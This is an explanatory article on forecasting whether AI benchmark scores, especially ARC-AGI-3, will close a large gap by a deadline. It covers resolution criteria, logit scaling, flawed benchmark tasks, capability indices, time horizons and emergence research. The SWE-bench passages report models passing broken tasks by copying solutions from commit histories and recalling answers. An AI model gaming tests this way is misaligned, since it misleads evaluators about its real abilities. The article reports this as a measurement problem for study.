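# Forecasting whether an AI benchmark score will close a large gap before a deadline

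## The question forecasters face

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Forecasters like them because a published score is a clear way to settle a bet. Forecasters often try to predict whether any AI system will reach a target score by a set date when the best result so far is still far below it.

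ARC-AGI-3 is a clear example from spring 2026. It is a collection of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that at the launch on 25 March, humans scored 100% and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time, scored a fraction of 1%. After the scoring changed in April, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Forecasters had to predict whether any model would reach 50% by the end of the year.

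In mid-June, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 52% chance, or roughly even odds, that a model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 1 January 2027 (*When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*).

### How a result becomes the best score

The best score on a benchmark is the highest accepted result by any AI system at a given date, so it depends on who accepts the results and which tasks are used. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, divides the games into three sets. Twenty-five are public, and anyone can play them, study them or train a model on them. Another 55 are semi-private. ARC Prize keeps these secret but has to send them to AI companies' servers to test their models, so they could leak. ARC Prize uses the remaining 55, which are fully private, to decide its own competition, in which entrants hand over their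 code.

A verified result is one that ARC Prize has produced or checked on a hidden set. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs a model once and spends at most $10,000 on the run. Self-reported results come from whoever built the system, usually on the public games. When ARC Prize launched its verification programme, it warned that self-reported results can't be compared directly because they use different tasks and prompting.

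The two kinds of result can differ greatly. A trader on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* pointed to a programmer who reported about 80% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a fairly simple harness, the software that sets what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The same model's verified score was 0.50%.

No fixed discount converts scores on public tasks into scores on hidden ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize, in its later testing policy, expects semi-private scores to be higher than public ones. On ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found a median of 25.6% among 38 self-reported public results and 54.5% among 18 semi-private ones. Several of the strongest commercial models appear only among the semi-private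 results, which helps explain the higher median.

### What the wording decides

A forecasting question needs a best score, a threshold (here 50%), a deadline (the end of 2026) and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding the answer. The gap is the threshold minus the best score, in this case 49.5 percentage points, although percentage points are a poor measure of distance when the score is so close to zero.

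Details of the resolution criteria can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved on that result, but a nearly identical question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), was still open in November 2025. A Manifold question used the same threshold but limited running costs to roughly $10,000, and a trader there argued that o3 did not qualify. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the run cost $4,560 per task, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the semi-private set then held 100 tasks, so the total was about $456,000, far above the limit. A cheaper o3 run at $26 per task would have met the limit, but it scored 75.7%.

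The choice of eligible systems matters as much. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved to no on 5 December 2025. Only the winning entry in the annual competition counted, so no commercial model outside the competition could have changed the answer. ARC Prize (2025) listed the winning entry at 24.03%.

ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days after a model's public release to publish a score, so a model released in mid-December may get its verified result in January, too late for a question resolved from the leaderboard on 31 December. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved*, on the 2025 competition, is drafted more carefully. It specifies which leaderboard column counts, excludes disqualified entries and moves the closing date if the organisers postpone.

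The ARC-AGI-3 markets fared worse. When ARC Prize changed its scoring in April, the creator of the 50% question wanted to keep the original rules but could not, because nobody outside ARC Prize can recompute scores on hidden games. The market switched to the new, more generous rules after traders had already placed bets. On the companion question about which lab would get there first, the creator leaned towards excluding other people's harnesses and asked traders for suggestions. ARC Prize's testing policy now lists two harnesses of its own, with separate results for each, so a question that names only "the verified leaderboard" leaves unclear which of them counts.

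### Three ways of reasoning

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past results and extending it. Its defenders hold that progress is steadier than it looks up close. *Straight lines on graphs*, by joelbkr, calls progress "remarkably regular" and says that most people accept this only after watching straight lines beat their own guesses. The author works on time-horizon measurements for METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. The essay's working assumption is that AI abilities, including the "fluid intelligence" that the ARC tests aim at, are at very different levels but improve at similar rates, doubling every three to seven months. The essay presents this as a starting point and says it is not literally true.

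Forecasters had almost no ARC-AGI-3 data from which to extrapolate a trend. The four frontier models in the April version of the paper scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the makers of the previous test in the series treated any score below 5% as probable noise. Forecasters therefore had to estimate the rate of progress from other measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, lists the ability to check several independent trend lines against one another as a strength of extrapolation. Such checks help establish the general pace of progress, but forecasters must still assume that scores on a new and unusual kind of test will keep to that pace.

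Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes applying Lindy's law to processes that nobody understands well, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of running at least t more. Dating the era of large-scale training from 2019 gives T = 7, so the chance of another two years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance of an earlier break is 22%, the figure given in the essay. For the nine months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and the end of 2026, the same formula gives about a 10% chance of a break. These are only the chances that the trend breaks, and a score could stay on trend and still reach 50% after the deadline.

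Other forecasters expect regime change, meaning a change in what produces the scores, after which the old trend no longer predicts their level or slope. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued along these lines in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why the best language model should not saturate ARC-AGI-1 within a year, that is, score so near the maximum that the test would no longer distinguish between systems. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*, Chollet called the question empirical but thought that existing methods had reached a plateau. He later called o3, a model that uses computation to reason before it answers, "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". The model's score bore out Patel's challenge, and Chollet had a case that reaching it took a new method, but a forecasting question resolves only on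 the score.

A trend can also break by slowing down. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as a series of technologies, each improving until it hit its limits and the next replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) looked for a similar levelling-off in METR's data. Astral Codex Ten lists their flattening curve among slowdowns that forecasters called too early, along with official projections of solar power and birth rates. Breaks are hard to establish even after the fact. Many people see a kink in METR's trend around 2024, but joelbkr counts only about 20 effective data points and thinks luck could account for part of it. A general expectation that "something will change" therefore widens the range of outcomes in both directions, and moving the forecast up or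 down requires a reason to expect a particular change.

The remaining approach uses design-intent signals, which are evidence that a benchmark's makers built it to resist current AI methods. For ARC-AGI-3, the signal comes from the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". ARC-AGI-3 targets AI's weakness at learning on the spot. In Fast Company's *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026), Chollet says that a system can acquire any skill by memorising, in effect by storing a lookup table, whereas intelligence is how efficiently it makes sense of tasks it has never seen. If current models mostly memorise, a test made of unfamiliar games should take longer to saturate than a test of knowledge. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk's *To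 Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that he was "bearish" and that only a system from "a completely new paradigm" would saturate ARC-AGI-3. Like many people, he combines design intent with regime change.

Some traders reasoned the same way. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16% around the start of May, and one participant cited the ban on harnesses and the squared penalty for wasted moves as signs that the makers had done all they could to make the test hard. But these arguments concern reaching the ceiling, and models may gain the first 50 points on a test quickly yet take years to gain the last 20. There is also evidence against relying on protective design. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) challenges the common assumption that private test sets guard a benchmark against saturation, and the survey of forecasting methods reports that many tests meant to challenge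 models for years saturated within months. A well-known weakness with $2 million in prize money attached also attracts people who want to fix it.

### Four causes of a jump

A jump is a rise from one best score to the next that is much larger than the earlier trend implied. Whether rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence depends on where the improvement comes from. Semafor reported that Chollet thinks any rapid improvement would represent such progress.

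He has in mind a better model. According to the foundation, years of training plain language models on more data with more computing power did little to raise their scores on ARC-AGI-1, and scores rose sharply once models could reason during the test.

A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when researchers gave it a handcrafted harness, but stayed at 0.0% on another game with the same harness. That harness mostly encoded knowledge of particular games. More general changes can also matter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let the model retain its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. Scores also depend on the computing budget. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure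 Modes* (2025) puts o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 at 53% after adjusting for computing power, compared with a headline score of 88%. However, o3 scored 75.7% at $26 per task, which suggests a smaller correction, so the size of this effect depends heavily on which runs one compares.

Training aimed at the test is harder for outsiders to detect. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the style of the benchmark, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, by accident or on purpose, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number code for colours in its written reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. This shows that ARC material was in the training data, but not how much it raised the model's score.

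Finally, the scoring can change. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in April 2026 ARC Prize began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best, and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. The foundation estimated the effect at about half a percentage point. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. In the April table, Opus leads with 0.50%. GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the new rules were supposed to be more lenient, so something besides the formula probably changed too.

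These causes differed widely in how far they could move the best score toward 50%. A scoring change worth half a point could double the best score and still leave nearly the whole gap. A harness could close much more of the gap if ARC Prize accepted the harness.

### How forecasts are judged

The usual check on a date forecast compares its median, the date with half the probability on either side, with the actual date. On the Metaculus question about when AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the community's median was 8 July 2026, but the answer turned out to be 20 December 2024, more than 18 months earlier. That was also before the range containing the middle half of the forecast's probability, which ran from June 2025 to March 2028. However, only four people had forecast, and even a well-calibrated group should see a quarter of outcomes fall before its middle range.

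The Brier score is the standard measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and forecasters average it over many questions. If the question is whether any model will reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 by the deadline, a forecast of 52% scores (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 if one does and (0.52 − 0)² = 0.27 if none does. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 or 0.01 in the same two cases.

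## Why percentage points mislead about distance

A steadily improving AI model doesn't gain benchmark points at a steady rate. When nearly every task is too hard for the model, a modest improvement lets it solve one or two more. In the middle of the range, many tasks are near the limit of its ability, so the same improvement adds many points. Near the top, the improvement adds few points because few remain to gain.

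The logistic model describes this S-shaped path with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)), where p is the expected score, a is the AI model's ability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Solving for a − d gives the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which measures how far ability lies above or below difficulty. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, meaning that ability equals difficulty, while scores of 2% and 98% have logits of −3.9 and 3.9. If ability rises at a constant rate, the logit of the score follows a straight line.

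### A jump without a change of pace

Take an invented benchmark on which the best score starts at 2% and ability rises by 0.5 logits a month.

| Month | Logit | Score | Straight line through months 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.9 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | −1.9 | 13% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 53% | 24% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 89% | 35% |

The score gains 11 points in the first four months and 40 in the next four, even though ability rises at the same pace throughout. The monthly gain in points is roughly that pace multiplied by p(1−p), or about 1 point at a score of 2% and 12.5 points at 50%. Someone who extended the first four months in percentage points would be 29 points too low at month 8 and 54 too low at month 12, and might mistake the faster gains for the arrival of a new method. Researchers dispute whether a similar effect explains the sudden gains in some training experiments.

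On ARC-AGI-3, going from 0.5% to 1% closes only 1% of the gap to 50% when measured in percentage points, but 13% when measured in logits (0.7 out of 5.3). The conversion to logits is rough because the score also penalises wasted moves, so it isn't a plain share of tasks solved.

### What a very low score reveals

The formula gives every task the same difficulty, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which flattens the curve. Suppose half the tasks in the invented benchmark are 2 logits easier than average and the other half are 2 logits harder. Almost all the solved tasks then come from the easy half, so a score of 2% puts ability 5.2 logits below the average difficulty instead of 3.9. At the same pace, the score takes more than ten months to reach 50%, compared with just under eight before. Ignoring the mixture therefore puts the predicted crossing too early.

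A score of zero gives only an upper bound on ability. If a model fails all 50 tasks on a test, its true success rate is probably below 5.8%, because at any higher rate it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing them all. A model could improve from 8 logits below the tasks' difficulty to 5 below, which is six months of progress in the invented example, and still probably solve none of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a much worse one when both score zero.

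One solved task out of 50 still leaves the model's true success rate very uncertain. The standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% interval of 0.05% to 10.6%, or −7.6 to −2.1 in logits. At half a logit a month, the model could be anywhere from 4 to 15 months away from 50%. If the model solved 10 tasks out of 500 instead, the interval would narrow to about 1% to 3.6%, and the range in time would be less than three months wide.

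These intervals treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool. If a forecasting question uses the same fixed tasks, there is no error from sampling tasks, but one success is still little evidence of how close the model came to solving the other 49.

### Floors and ceilings

Some tests have a floor above zero. On a four-option exam, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 30% includes only 5 of the 75 points that require any ability. Faulty tasks can also put the ceiling below 100%. With a floor f and a ceiling c, the formula becomes p = f + (c − f)/(1 + e^−(a−d)).

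Two audits of coding benchmarks by OpenAI show how large the ceiling effect can be and why it's hard to estimate. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. The model receives the description and the code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

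About 82 of the problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could solve them legitimately, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like a slowdown. That rise is 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.2 logits, more than three times as much, if the ceiling is 83.6%.

However, models can score above such a ceiling by remembering answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a detail that the task description didn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included that detail, which came from the software's release notes.

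OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above the ceiling of about 70% implied by subtracting the broken tasks. At 80.3%, the leading model failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents identified as broken.

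Part of the explanation is that "broken" doesn't always mean "unsolvable". Some tests accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%, which would imply a ceiling between 76% and 85%. A 50% threshold would be reachable under any of these estimates, but a forecast for an 85% threshold could depend mainly on the faulty tasks.

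### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Any one benchmark measures progress well only while scores are in its middle range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) joins many benchmarks to obtain a longer record. The method links benchmarks through the models they have in common. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and models B and C on another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

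The researchers gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, keeping only models with results on at least four. They then assumed that each score follows the logistic formula with one addition, a slope for each benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C−D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty has a low α and a flat curve. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

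This still doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does multiplying every slope by a constant and dividing every capability and difficulty by it. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The models that set records improved by an average of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, although the pace may have changed in 2024. The fit uses no release dates, so the method doesn't build in a steady rise.

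Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same formula but replaces the single best fit with a Bayesian fit that gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Equal gaps in percentage points can also be very different distances because benchmarks have different slopes. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Epoch AI calculates that going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI-1 and 35 on WeirdML. By the same formula, going from 2% to 50% would take about 19 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 49 on WeirdML. At the same pace of progress, closing that gap would take more than two and a half times as long on WeirdML.

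The scale assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found exceptions even among well-known models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. The problem gets worse when people are placed on the same scale. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1 and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore uses four abilities, including one for abstract puzzles and one for long step-by-step tasks. Using four abilities predicted withheld scores better than using one. But the table of results was only 6% full, and the four abilities formed a stable pattern only after the researchers added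 assumptions about which people and models should outperform which.

The formula is also least certain for scores near zero, where a forecaster with a large gap needs it most. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-curve, but the two differ at low scores. On the S-curve, a gradual rise from 0.1% to 1% is an early sign of progress, whereas the cut-off line stays at zero until ability reaches a certain level and then climbs steadily. The researchers also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest hard benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. A forecast that uses those difficulty estimates without correction will tend to predict too late a date for closing the gap.

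According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's ECI can shift when new results arrive, even if its own scores haven't changed. A forecasting question about reaching a certain ECI therefore needs to specify which edition of the index counts.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve but takes difficulty from human working time instead of inferring it from AI scores. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes, the organisation has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between one second and more than 20 hours. People attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time. An AI model then tries each task, typically eight times, and METR fits this curve to its results:

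p = 1/(1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for a task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks so that no one group dominates.

The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours when β is 1 and 30 minutes when β is 0.5. Two models with the same h can therefore differ greatly in reliability on shorter tasks.

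The main assumption is that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Most of those outcomes therefore depend on something other than length. The human times are also noisy, and METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

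The time-horizon scale is least reliable for the strongest models, which have solved most of the long tasks, so few remain to show their limit. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks.

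METR also tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it extended further into the long tasks.

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the set of tasks used to measure it can saturate like any other benchmark. Forecasters should be wary of fitting a precise trend through values above 16 hours.

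METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks help with the upper limit, but the open-ended ones exposed a different weakness. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. A horizon measured on automatically scored software tasks is therefore good evidence about similar benchmarks, but weaker evidence about tests of judgement or unfamiliar games.

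### From a trend to a probability

A forecaster who has a trend in ability can turn it into a probability by comparing the expected position at the deadline with the uncertainty around it. Let L be the current logit, g the monthly pace, t the number of months left and K the logit of the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of being above the threshold at the deadline is:

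P = Φ((L + g × t − K)/s)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The total error is s = √(s₀² + (t × s₁)²), where s₀ is the error in the starting point and s₁ is the error in the pace, whose effect grows with time t.

Suppose a model has solved 1 task out of 50 and the threshold is 50%. Then L is −3.9, K is 0 and the starting error is about 1 logit. Let the pace be 0.5 logits a month with an error of 0.1, or 20% of the pace. That is about twice the relative error implied by Ho and colleagues' interval for overall capability, which is a reasonable allowance for a single benchmark.

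| Months to deadline | Expected logit | Total error | Chance of being above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 22% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 67% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 91% |

The central estimate crosses 50% just before month 8. A forecaster who used only that date would confidently answer no for the six-month deadline and yes for the nine-month one, although the yes has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Halving the starting measurement error lowers the six-month probability from 22% to 13%, because when the central estimate falls short of the threshold, less uncertainty makes a crossing less likely.

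The calculation assumes that the pace continues, that progress is smooth, and that errors in the starting score and the pace are independent. In practice, the best score stays flat until a company releases a stronger model. The starting score may also be slightly too high, since the best of many noisy results is often a lucky one.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used simulation instead of a formula. For each plausible set of model abilities, its researchers measured how fast the record-setting models had improved over a year and a half, then projected when that pace would bring models to various levels of human performance. On abstract puzzles, the middle estimate was that models would match experts in spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. The 95% intervals extended several years further. Those intervals understate the uncertainty because *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities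 Index* bases the dates on six of its ten runs. The other four fit the scores equally well but placed the best models below the average person on the same puzzles.

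## Do abilities appear suddenly in training experiments?

In a training experiment, researchers compare models that differ in only a few respects, such as size, training compute, or random starting values. This makes it easier to tell whether a sudden gain comes from scale alone than comparing commercial models, which differ in many ways at once.

Most of these experiments concern pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often change less smoothly.

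### Emergent abilities and the reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On an arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

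Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If an answer counts only when every step is right, the score hides progress on the individual steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all L steps right is then p^L. For a 20-step answer:

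| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |

The number of wrong steps falls evenly while the success rate rises from 1% to 36%. Tests with few questions make the rise look even more sudden. If the model had a 0.70 probability of getting each step right, it would get about one answer in 1,250 right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 92% of the time.

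Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only exact answers as correct, performance on problems with longer answers seemed to improve suddenly with model size. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

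Schaeffer and his co-authors also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. They could also create an apparent jump on purpose. Image classifiers that improved smoothly seemed to improve suddenly when the score required them to classify several images in a row correctly. However, they said that some emergent abilities might still be real.

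Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave the correct answers more probability even while scores stayed near chance. But the researchers couldn't use this to predict how large a model had to be before its score would rise.

### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions have only one step, so the p^L formula doesn't explain sudden gains on them. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty of predicting these scores to the wrong answer choices. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each step of the calculation from the model's raw probabilities to its final score.

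On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a science exam unrelated to ARC Prize's tests, the raw probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers counted only the probability assigned to the listed options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets all 0.6. Predicting whether a model will answer correctly therefore also requires predicting the probability it gives each wrong option, and those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude between models that give the correct option the same probability.

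A smoother metric may not be enough to make scores predictable. The 2023 paper made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the right option. But the 2024 paper found that the Brier score also depends on the wrong options and was still much harder to predict than the raw probability of the right one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment to check how often task scores follow a simple curve as loss falls. It found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 tasks showed sudden gains. The rest had scores that were noisy, got worse with scale, changed direction or showed no visible trend.

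Scores on the same task can also follow different patterns in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one experiment but followed a clean trend in another that used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one experiment showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models. Forecasters who have only a few scores near zero face the same problem, since a flat line may mean only that the models are too similar.

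Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two earlier projects and note that better techniques could make predictions more reliable. Their result is about individual tasks, and scores averaged over many tasks tend to be smoother.

### Predicting a rise before it starts

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when models would begin to score above chance on a task, using only models that still scored at chance. They fine-tuned these models, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve at a lower level of general ability than models given only a few examples in a prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, improvement begins at an even lower level.

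The researchers used versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to fit the formula E = k × (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the score starts to rise, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

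The predictions were accurate on all four tasks, but the method worked further ahead on some than on others. On MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), it could predict the start of the rise from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, it needed models trained with about half. Prediction is much easier once a score has started to rise. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI, which predicted some of GPT-4's scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

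They also tried the method on a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's three LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, all scored 0.16% or less. The method predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The researchers had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

This is the closest experimental match to a forecast that starts from a score near zero, but it predicts when the score will start to rise, which may be long before it reaches 50%. It also requires access to the model's weights and often a few hundred training examples of the task. Someone forecasting a commercial model's score on hidden games usually has neither.

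Snell and colleagues also found evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the sudden rise remained when they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of the share of questions it answered correctly.

### Identical models with different luck

Most experiments train one model at each size, so a lucky run can look like an effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

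In one experiment, researchers trained small models of different sizes, 200 at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained a single model at each size could therefore see either a smooth rise or a sudden one, depending on the random seed.

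One change was abrupt even across all the random seeds. The smallest models never succeeded, but a group of highly successful models appeared at three layers. Most individual runs improved only at larger sizes, so the minimum size for an ability can be well below the size at which researchers first notice it.

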